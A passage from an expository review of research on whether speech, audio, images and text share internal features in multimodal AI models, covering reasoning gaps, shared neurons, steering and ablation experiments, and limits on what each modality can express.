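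They also measured, at every layer, how much more probable the correct answer was than the most probable wrong answer. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 of the 1,000 reasoning questions correctly only with text, and 107 only with speech. In the last six layers, the correct answer's lead in probability was on average 0.14 larger with text than with speech in the first group, and 0.23 larger with speech than with text in the second.

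Hsu and colleagues conclude that speech and text align in the middle layers but diverge when the model forms its answer. The late divergence is unsurprising, since the last layers produce the answers that define the two groups. The similarity in the middle layers is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that speech and text matched on the questions where only one of them led to the right answer.

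The table still supports the main conclusion that similar states don't guarantee equal performance. A weak match doesn't guarantee a large reasoning gap either, since Qwen2-Audio has the weakest match and the smallest gap. A small gap can mean that a model also reasons poorly from text.

Most of the gap between Qwen2.5-Omni's reasoning from text and from speech comes from one type of question, a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth. The model answered 89.6% of these correctly from text but only 52.0% from speech, little better than guessing yes or no. Its accuracy on questions about following directions was the same for both. Poor speech recognition alone can't easily explain why the gap depends on the type of question.

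The length of speech input may contribute slightly to the model's errors on speech. At the position where the model produces its answer, the late layers spread their attention over 3.7 times as many tokens for speech as for text. Playing the recordings 1.2 times as fast corrected the answers to 61 of 178 questions that the model had got right only from text. But overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, so the faster speech must have made other answers wrong.

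### Sending the words as text

A different design can remove most of the accuracy gap. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) built TextPro-SLM, which converts speech into ordinary text tokens and adds a single vector that summarises how the speaker sounded. Averaged over six tests, it scored 0.7 points lower on spoken questions than its underlying language model did on written ones. By the same measure, the gap was 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 21.2 for Qwen2-Audio.

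The gap was wider for every model on questions that required harder reasoning. On spoken mathematics questions, the gap was 5.0 points for TextPro-SLM, 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 29.2 for Kimi-Audio, another recent model.

These results show that a language model can answer spoken questions almost as well as written ones. They don't show that speech and text share features, because the language model receives the words as a transcript rather than as sound. The added vector is more relevant to that question. With it, TextPro-SLM recognised a speaker's emotion in 60.5% of recordings and gender in 88.6%, about as well as the best competing models. Without training on such tasks, its average accuracy across emotion, gender, age and accent fell from 64.8% to 35.0%. The language model could already read transcripts, but it had to learn what the vector meant.

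Tone of voice can give speech an advantage over text. Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text alone on a test that includes questions about stress, pauses and emotion. The format of the model's answers contributed to the difference.

### Recognising German by ear and by eye

In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) tested whether multilingual models use the same neurons to recognise which language they are receiving in speech and in text. They had Qwen2-Audio and Meta's translation model SeamlessM4T translate German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese sentences into English, giving each sentence once as text and once as synthetic speech.

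For each of five languages, researchers listed the 1,000 neurons whose activity best distinguished it from the other four, with separate lists for speech and text. They then calculated the share of neurons on one modality's lists that also appeared on any of the other modality's lists. In Qwen2-Audio, this share was 45–47%, and the shared neurons were almost always listed for the same language in both modalities. In SeamlessM4T, the share was only 5–7%.

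Randomly chosen neurons from the same parts of the networks gave 14–16%, so the figure for SeamlessM4T is below chance. The model seems to use mostly different neurons to recognise spoken and written German. At later points in the translation, the few shared neurons often stood for related languages, such as French in one modality and Spanish in the other.

Nakai and colleagues suggest that the encoders may explain the difference, though they call this speculative. Qwen2-Audio's encoder came from Whisper, which was trained to turn speech into text, while SeamlessM4T's was first trained on speech alone. SeamlessM4T also has a separate encoder for text, whereas Qwen2-Audio passes text straight into the network that processes the encoded speech.

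Nakai and colleagues found a large overlap between speech and text in Qwen2-Audio, while Hsu and colleagues found a weak match in the same model. Both may be right, because Nakai and colleagues looked for neurons that identify a language, while Hsu and colleagues used CKA, which compares whole states that also represent the content of a sentence. A model could represent "this is German" in the same way for speech and text but represent some of the sentence's content differently.

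Shared neurons matter only if changing them affects both modalities. In a second experiment, Nakai and colleagues found the neurons that best distinguished the output language when SeamlessM4T transcribed speech. They set these neurons to their typical values for another language, which made German speech, for example, come out in Chinese characters. They then made the same change while the model repeated a written text.

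With neurons chosen at a late point in the output, the average share of tokens in the intended script was 81% for speech input and 40% for text input. With random neurons, it was close to zero. So SeamlessM4T's control over the output language is partly shared between speech and text, even though few of the neurons for recognising the input language are. This is less surprising given that the output is text in both tasks. In Qwen2-Audio, the change carried over from speech to text much less well, despite the larger overlap in the first experiment.

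### Sounds that languages have in common

Spoken languages can also share features of sound. Zada and colleagues played audiobooks of *The Little Prince* in English, French and Chinese to Whisper and compared its states for matching sentences. The similarity between languages increased through the encoder, which processes the sound, and peaked in its last layer. In the decoder, which produces the text, the similarity peaked in the middle layers, as in language models that receive only text.

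To find out what the encoder's states had in common, Zada and colleagues identified 63 speech sounds in the audiobooks, 19 of which occurred in all three languages. They trained simple classifiers to detect these 19 sounds in one language and tested them on the others. Classifiers trained on the last layer transferred better between languages than those trained on the first, and transfer was better between English and French than between English and Chinese.

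They also used brain scans of more than 100 people who had listened to the story in their native language. They learned a mapping from Whisper's states for one language to its listeners' brain activity, then applied the same mapping to the other two languages. The encoder's states helped predict activity in the early auditory cortex across languages, while the decoder's states were better at predicting activity in areas that process language.

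Different languages can share features of a continuous signal, in a model and apparently in the brain. The brain results don't show that these features are purely acoustic. Whisper learned to transcribe and translate, so the last layer of its encoder may already represent some of the meaning of the speech.

### A bark and the word "dog"

Non-speech sounds can show whether audio must contain words to share features with text. Wu and colleagues gave SALMONN, a language model that accepts audio, 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking" or "playing cello". In the middle layers, a clip's hidden state was more similar to that of its own label than to those of other labels. Adding vectors from English words for other animals could also make the model mistake mammal sounds for non-mammal sounds, and vice versa.

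This was a single model, and the first test is easy to pass, as with images. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, using 24 labels for nine animals, five emotions, two genders and eight spoken languages. They used 500 recordings for each of the four attributes and five short descriptions for each label, such as "The speaker feels angry."

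Cosine similarity barely distinguished matching labels from mismatched ones. Lin and colleagues compared every audio label with every text label and calculated how much of the variation in similarity came from whether the two labels matched. The share was below 2% in every model for emotion, gender and language, and at most 9.7% for animals. Nearly all the remaining variation came from labels that were similar to everything.

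A hypothetical model with three neurons shows how this happens. The first neuron is always very active, the second responds to dogs and the third to cats.

| Input | Always active | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Meow | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Text about a dog | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Text about a cat | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The bark has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the text about a dog and 0.976 with the text about a cat. The "dog" neuron responds to both the bark and the text about a dog, but the first neuron accounts for almost the entire score.

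Lin and colleagues therefore measured how distinctive each neuron is for a label. If $\mu^m(c)$ is the average activity for label $c$ in modality $m$, and there are $n$ labels, the distinctiveness is

$$s^m(c) = \mu^m(c) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c'\neq c}\mu^m(c')$$

In the example, subtracting the meow from the bark gives (0, 2, −2), and subtracting the cat text from the dog text gives (0, 1, −1). The "dog" neuron is the most distinctive in both. In the real models, Lin and colleagues listed the 100 or 200 most distinctive neurons for each label, once for audio and once for text. They call the neurons on both lists cross-modal concept neurons.

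Matching labels shared more neurons than mismatched ones for all four attributes in all three models. The difference was statistically significant in all nine testable cases, which exclude gender because it has only two labels. Label matching now explained between 9% and 92% of the variation.

The overlap was far from complete. In one of the models, it averaged 0.09 to 0.13, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. About 17 to 23 of every 100 neurons on each list were therefore also on the other. Chance would produce almost no overlap, since such a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

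It is less clear that looking at single neurons made the difference, because the new method also subtracts the average of the other labels, which the cosine comparison did not. In the invented model, this subtraction alone is enough to change the bark's cosine similarity to 1 with the dog text and −1 with the cat text. A fairer test would also subtract the averages before comparing whole states.

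### Making a model hear happiness in silence

If audio and text use the same neurons, a change worked out from text alone should affect what a model recognises in sound. Lin and colleagues tested this by steering only the shared neurons. While the model processed a recording with label $r$, such as a sad voice, they moved each shared neuron $i$ of the target label $t$, such as "happy", by the difference between the two labels in text:

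$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \lambda\,\big(\mu_i^{\text{text}}(t) - \mu_i^{\text{text}}(r)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activity and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. Lin and colleagues counted how often the model then chose the target label and compared this with the result for five random sets of the same number of neurons.

| Attribute | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
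|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sound | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Emotion | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gender | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Spoken language | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Total | 18 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

The table shows the number of labels for which the shared neurons worked significantly better than the random ones. This was true for 35 of 48 labels in the first two models. In one of the strongest cases, steering with the shared neurons made Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% of them without steering and 45% with the best random set.

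The silent recordings make it unclear whether steering changed how the model processed the audio or only its answer. The shared neurons are mostly in later layers, and some may only make the word "happy" more likely. Lin and colleagues found that steering also worked when they applied it only at the audio positions, which come before the question. This makes a simple bias towards one answer less likely, but a later layer could still get the word from those positions.

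Random neurons are also a weak comparison. A better one would be neurons distinctive for "happy" in text but not in audio. If these neurons steered the model equally well, the overlap would not explain the effect.

### Switching the shared neurons off

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the models depend on the shared neurons. They set all the shared neurons for one attribute to zero, gradually enlarging the set by using longer lists, and measured accuracy on that attribute and on the other three each time. The first number in each cell is how many neurons they had to switch off before accuracy on the chosen attribute fell by more than 10% and stayed down. The second is the same count for the other attributes.

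| Attribute | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sound | 1,745 / 36,014 | 984 / 123,275 | 5,973 / 5,973 |
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 5,862 / 180,203 | 10,336 / 26,763 |
| Gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 74,073 / 251,664 | 317 / 93,948 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 19,538 / 102,782 | 5,430 / 5,430 |

In ten of the twelve cases, performance on the chosen attribute declined first. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this took only 0.2–0.7% of the neurons in the layers studied. The gender result for Audio Flamingo 3 is unreliable because it held in only 39% of repetitions with resampled test questions.

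When Lin and colleagues used descriptions that avoided the label, such as "furious" for "angry", they selected largely the same neurons, and switching those neurons off had nearly the same effect. The neurons therefore seem to represent the attribute rather than a particular word.

Switching off the neurons most specific to audio reduced accuracy about as much as switching off the shared ones. Recognition therefore depends on the shared neurons, but not clearly more than on others that respond to sound. The test also switched off sets of neurons larger than the original lists. Those lists had at most 200 shared neurons for each of five emotions, or at most 1,000 in total, but accuracy on emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni fell and stayed low only after Lin and colleagues had switched off 1,618. The most distinctive shared neurons may be enough to identify a match between audio and text but not to perform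 the whole task.

### The same sound in different models

Continuity explains little of this, since speech, emotion in a voice and animal sounds are all continuous, yet models process each of them with some of the neurons they use for text. Qwen2.5-Omni answers spoken general-knowledge questions almost as well as written ones. The extra length of recordings may reduce accuracy somewhat, but the experiment with faster speech suggests that the effect is small.

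Sounds can also share features with text when no words convey the attribute being tested. Across the three models, steering worked for 13 of 15 emotion labels, 12 of 27 animal labels and 14 of 24 spoken-language labels. Of these attributes, only the language can be identified from the words themselves. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because each attribute has a different number of possible labels. The labels are also all words, so the tests cover only the part of a voice that English can name. They don't show whether a model shares any features with text for the differences between one angry voice and another.

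The role of the encoder is harder to judge, because none of these studies compares models with an encoder to models that take in raw sound. The contrast between Qwen2-Audio and SeamlessM4T is consistent with what CLIP and BEIT suggested for images, that sharing depends on what an encoder learned before it was connected to the language model. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the contrast can't establish that this is the cause.

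The largest differences are between models that receive the same kind of sound. When general-knowledge questions were spoken, one model scored about 3 points lower and another about 59 points lower. Steering towards a spoken language worked for seven of eight languages in Qwen2.5-Omni but for only one of eight in DeSTA2.5-Audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a transcript of any speech it detects, which may have continued to show the actual language during steering. Transcripts can't explain its weak results for animal sounds, which hardly ever produce one. Its language model comes from a different family and stayed frozen during audio training, but Lin and colleagues can't tell which of these differences matters.

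How closely a model relates speech to text also depends on its training goal. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, only the model trained to align speech with text usually placed the two closest together. So if one audio model shares few features between sound and text, that is weak evidence that sound itself is the cause.

A fair comparison with languages would run Lin and colleagues' test on angry voices and on English and Finnish descriptions of anger, all in the same model. If the two descriptions shared far more neurons with each other than either did with the voices, sound would share less with text than languages share with each other. Researchers would need to test several models, without any transcripts, before attributing the difference to sound.

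## What one modality can express and another cannot

Two inputs can share a feature only for content that both carry. A photo of a dog shows the exact outline of its ears, which few texts describe, and a text can state that the dog must stay out of the pond, which the photo doesn't show. This limits how much images and text can share, however well a model learns. But text conveys more sensory information than one might expect, and it is often unclear whether words can't express the missing content or people just seldom write about it.

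### A photograph and a paragraph

Suppose someone photographs a dog beside a pond and writes, "My neighbour's dog Bella isn't allowed in the pond, but she swims there most mornings." The table shows which facts the photograph and the sentence each establish.

| Fact | Photograph | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| There is a dog and a pond | Settled | Settled |
| The outline of the white patch on its coat | Settled | Open |
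| Where each reed stands | Settled | Open |
| The dog's name | Open | Settled |
| Whether it may enter the pond | Open | Settled |
| How often it swims there | Open | Roughly settled |
| How much it weighs | Open | Open |

Only the dog is in both the photo and the paragraph. A model could use one "dog" feature for both, but a feature for the outline of the patch would respond only to the photo, and a feature for permission only to the paragraph.

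This is only one pair. Another owner might write that the patch looks like a map of Italy, and another photo might include a "No swimming" sign. Other captions can supply what one caption omits, so the only limit that more text can't change comes from content that no text could state.

### How extra content lowers a similarity score

A simple case shows how unshared content affects CKA. Suppose an image model and a text model have $s$ features in common, the image model has $a$ others and the text model has $b$ others. If all the features are equally strong and vary independently, then

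$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{(s+a)(s+b)}}$$

If the image model has all 4 of the text model's features and 12 others, their CKA score is 4 / √(16 × 4), or 0.5, only half the maximum. In practice, CKA gives most weight to the strongest features, so the score can stay high if the unshared ones are weak.

*Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote et al., 2025) tested this limit with artificial data. Two networks learned separately to predict a label from numbers, some of which both networks received and some of which only one did. The more the label depended on the unshared numbers, the lower the maximum CKA between the networks.

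The researchers also scrambled one network's input without losing information, which lowered CKA. Deeper networks could compensate when the label depended mostly on the common numbers, but extra depth helped much less when the private numbers mattered more. A larger model may therefore overcome a difference in form, such as that between English and Finnish, but not a difference in content.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues took real photos with captions and deleted random letters from the captions or replaced pixels with noise, and the agreement between DINOv2 and language models fell. This is weaker evidence, because deleting letters removes content shared with the photo without adding any that is found only in the text.

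### When one representation predicts the other better

CKA is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether one model's content includes the other's. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, used a measure that can. For each item, they found its nearest neighbour in one model and looked up that neighbour's rank in the other:

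$$\Delta(X\to Y) = \frac{2}{N-1}\times(\text{average rank in } Y \text{ of the nearest neighbour in } X)$$

$N$ is the number of items. The measure is near 0 if $X$ predicts $Y$ well and near 1 if $X$ doesn't predict $Y$ at all. When one artificial representation contained all the numbers in another plus some extra ones, the larger one predicted the smaller one better than the smaller one predicted the larger one.

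Acevedo and colleagues found that captions predicted photos better than photos predicted captions, the opposite of what we would expect if photos contained everything in their captions and more. They joined five captions for each photo and compared the states of the language model DeepSeek-V3 with those of the image model DINOv2. Their measure, which is lower when prediction is better, was about 0.10 from text to images and about 0.30 from images to text. Among 1,000 photos, those values correspond to average ranks of about 50 and 150.

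One explanation is that a model doesn't keep all the information in its input. DINOv2 learned without captions and may not separate the activities and relationships that people mention. DeepSeek-V3 is also more than 2,000 times larger than DINOv2, although a much smaller language model gave similar results. So the measurement reflects what these models keep, and doesn't show that captions contain more information than photos.

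Unlike images and text, English and Italian translations predicted each other equally well in the middle layers of DeepSeek-V3, where prediction was most accurate. English was the better predictor mainly in later layers. The comparison favours languages, because one model processed both languages while separate models processed images and text.

### Paraphrase between languages

Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers choose between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue). English has no one-word equivalent of either, but can express the difference in two words. Most words called untranslatable can likewise be translated with a phrase.

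The philosopher Jerrold Katz defended a general version of this idea, known as effability, which holds that every natural language has a sentence to express any thought a person can have. Critics object that paraphrases often preserve the facts but not the tone or emphasis, and that some languages lack the words for whole areas of thought. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) discusses the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words. Pirahã speakers can match large sets of objects one to one but fail when they have to remember the quantity.

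A defender can reply that any language could add number words. That reply weakens the thesis, because a language that needs new words to express a thought can't express it yet. Exact equivalence may be too strict a test, though. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, so two English speakers would often fail that test.

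Languages may not express exactly the same thoughts, but they can usually get close with a few extra words. This weaker thesis is enough for comparing modalities.

### Describing a picture and copying it

A long description can convey some of what a photo shows, much as a paraphrase conveys the meaning of a word. "Light blue" works as a paraphrase because English speakers already distinguish light from dark. They also know what dogs and ponds are, but they have no familiar outline to match the white patch. Each extra sentence can narrow down the patch's shape without specifying it exactly.

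Xie and Alanwar give the example of a game in which one person describes a picture and another draws it from the description. The drawing is never identical, but a third person can usually guess what the picture shows. One image compression method now uses the same idea. It stores a caption and a little extra visual information, from which a network generates a realistic picture. This takes about 0.003 bits per pixel, or under 100 bytes for a 512 by 512 image, but much of the detail in the generated picture doesn't come from the original.

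In experiments by Koepke and colleagues, the benefit of longer captions levelled off well before the longest ones. This doesn't show whether better descriptions would help more, because a model generated the captions and determined which details they included.

One trivial way to put a whole photo into text is to write out its pixel values. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers, or about 300 pages with 500 numbers on each. This list isn't a description, because a reader can't tell from it that the photo shows a dog. Koepke and colleagues point out that such an encoding keeps the information but loses the structure that makes each modality useful. For example, when one pixel lies directly below another in the photo, their values are 672 numbers apart in the list.

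The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished between digital and analogue ways of conveying a fact. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" conveys this fact in digital form because it gives no further detail about the coffee. A picture conveys it in analogue form because it can't show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much there is and how dark it is. By this standard, the pixel values of a photo of a dog are analogue even though they are digits, because they convey that there is a dog only along with everything else in the photo.

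Language models can find some patterns in image data. According to Xie and Alanwar, a model trained mainly on text compressed small pieces of photos to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. But a model can predict the next pixel from earlier ones without any concept of what the image shows, such as a dog. Text can express any image in the sense that someone could write out its pixels, but that doesn't imply that images and text share features.

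### What text conveys about colour, pitch and taste

A short code such as #FF0000 can specify a single colour by giving its amounts of red, green and blue. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models pairs of these codes and asked how similar the colours were. They ran similar tests for five other kinds of sensation. Each prompt included three examples of people's ratings.

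| Sensation | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The three highest scores are for sensations with standard numerical scales, so a model could partly calculate the similarities from the numbers. But numerical distance alone can't explain why the models rated notes exactly an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do. The score for consonants is low partly because people disagree about them. Two halves of the human ratings correlated at only 0.46.

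GPT-4's training included images, but it improved on the other models by about as much for pitch (0.16) as for colour (0.15). This suggests that most of what it learned about colour came from text. Still, a colour code is closer to a pixel value than to a description, so the test is weak evidence of how well ordinary words convey colours.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares multilingual models' hidden states for colour descriptions with a colour space designed to reflect how different colours look to people. The match was strongest in the middle layers and mostly faded in later ones. It was three to four times stronger for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", than for others, such as "dull teal". Text seems to convey colours best where a language has a common name for them. Training on images may help with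 finer distinctions. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites a comparison of 16 networks in which CLIP came closest to the fine structure of people's colour judgements.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of concepts. Four models rated about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Some scales were general, such as how pleasant or concrete a concept is. Others measured how strongly people experience it through each of six senses, or through movements of five parts of the body. The table counts the scales on which the tests did not show that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

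| Model | Trained on | General (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models did not reach the human level on any sensory or movement scale. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on scales closely related to vision, and closeness to vision explained 70% of the variation in gains. It explained 26% for Gemini and its text-only predecessor, PaLM. But the models also differ in size and training text, and GPT-4 came very close to the human level on taste, which pictures can't convey.

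Low scores may also mean that a model encodes knowledge that its ratings don't reflect. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of some words and tested it on others. The correlation between the model's arrangement of concepts and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.577, so much of what the model learned carried over between languages. Training on sensory questions in another format helped far less. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, so the experiment doesn't isolate what a model can learn from text.

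All of these ratings are about the senses, but they contain no sensation. A model can learn that people experience flowers strongly through smell without having any feature for how a rose smells. Xu and colleagues measured whether models know facts like the one about flowers, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model has a feature for the smell itself.

What text conveys also depends on the language it is written in. Xie and Alanwar cite a survey of 20 languages in which smell was the hardest sense to put into words in most of them. But speakers of Jahai, in Malaysia, have about a dozen abstract words for smells and name smells as consistently as they name colours. English text contains little information about smells partly because English has few words for them, so the limit isn't entirely due to text as a modality.

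### "Not", "must" and "most"

Images can also lack content that text expresses. A photo of an empty kennel shows no dog, but it also shows no cat and no piano. Someone who writes "There is no dog in the kennel" picks out one of many absences, usually because they expected a dog. Koepke and colleagues count negation and abstraction among the things that text encodes and images don't.

A photo of ten chairs, seven of them red, shows that most of the chairs are red. It also shows that exactly seven are red and that three are not, without singling out any of these facts. An image model could still have a feature for a large proportion of red things, and "most" could activate the same feature in text.

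Obligation is harder to show in an image than in text. Two photos of a dog beside a pond can be identical even if the dog is allowed to swim in only one of them. A sign with a crossed-out swimmer would express the rule, but only to someone who knows the convention, so the sign works much like a written word.

A multimodal model can still answer questions about absence. For example, it can look for a dog in a picture of a kennel and answer "no" when asked whether there is one. This requires a shared feature for dogs, but the feature for "no" may be active only at the text positions, so a correct answer is weak evidence that images and text share a feature for negation. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have failed to recognize what the picture contains or, if the question includes "not", misunderstood that word.

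A stricter test would start with a text feature that responds to descriptions of absence, such as "an empty kennel" or "a chair with nobody in it". Researchers would check whether the feature also responds to photos in which something is conspicuously missing, but not to photos that just happen to contain no dogs or people. They would then switch the feature off at the image positions and check whether the model's output still mentioned the absence.

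### Text tasks that improve after training on pictures

Some content, such as routes and positions, may be easy to express in text but hard to learn from it. Anyone can write "the library is north of the station", but pictures show such relations all the time.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. They then tested the models on mazes and maps presented only as text. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 3 billion active parameters. The last column is the average of the last four test points during training, calculated from the paper's figures.

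| Image–text data | Final accuracy | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 38.1% |
| 25 billion tokens | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 50 billion tokens | 38.0% | 36.6% |
| 75 billion tokens | 41.4% | 42.1% |

The model with the most image data did best on both measures, and its lead over the text-only model was larger than in small models. But accuracy often changed by several points from one test to the next, and the model with 50 billion tokens had a slightly lower average than the text-only model. The evidence for a benefit is therefore only suggestive.

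The improvement might also come from the captions and web pages around the images, since these contain extra text about places and positions. The spatial gains in *More Than Seeing* are harder to explain this way, because its versions with real and blank images received the same text.

If the gains hold up, they are evidence for shared features, because a model that kept pictures and text entirely separate could hardly use what it had learned from pictures to solve a written maze. They also show that a text-only model can be weak on content that text is able to express, since these mazes and maps were in text.

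### Is the overlap enough?

Someone who expects convergence can accept that images and text each have content the other lacks, and still argue that most useful concepts lie in the overlap. People need to talk about dogs, colours, positions and moods, so languages have words for them. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that the colour vocabularies of more than a hundred languages come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and precision. On this view, text leaves out the exact position of each reed because hardly anyone needs it.

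*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests testing whether sensory input matters for a concept by comparing how text-only models and models with sensory input represent it. If the representations don't differ measurably, there is little reason to say that sensory input matters for that concept. The results could be very different for dogs and ponds than for smells.

The reply's main problem is that usefulness depends on the task. The outline of a white patch doesn't matter in most conversations, but someone may need it to identify a lost dog. Koepke and colleagues also found that image models agree with each other much more than they agree with language models, so such details aren't just noise.

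*To Align or Not to Align* (2025) reports that forcing two modalities to match can make a model worse when most of the useful information is in only one of them. When the information was partly shared and partly private to one modality, some pressure to match helped, but too much made the model worse.

Some information is in neither modality alone. The same study estimates that, in television clips, more information about sarcasm required both picture and sound (0.20) than was present in each (0.14), and almost none was unique to either one (0.02 and 0.01). For example, a cheerful voice may be sarcastic only when the face looks bored. Encouraging the two modalities to match still improved performance, so alignment is not always harmful when some information is in only one modality or requires both.

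Speech gives a clearer example of this loss. Xie and Alanwar describe a test with 2,000 artificial recordings in which the voice contradicts the words, such as a young voice saying "I am an elderly adult". Twelve audio models gave the answer that fitted the voice in 6% to 31% of cases and the one that fitted the words in 64%. In encoders trained for speech recognition, information about pitch, volume and the speaker faded in deeper layers as the states came to match the words. Some of this information reached the language models, but they still answered from the words. A model can therefore become more similar to text by discarding what only the voice conveys, so a higher similarity score alone doesn't show that the model has improved.
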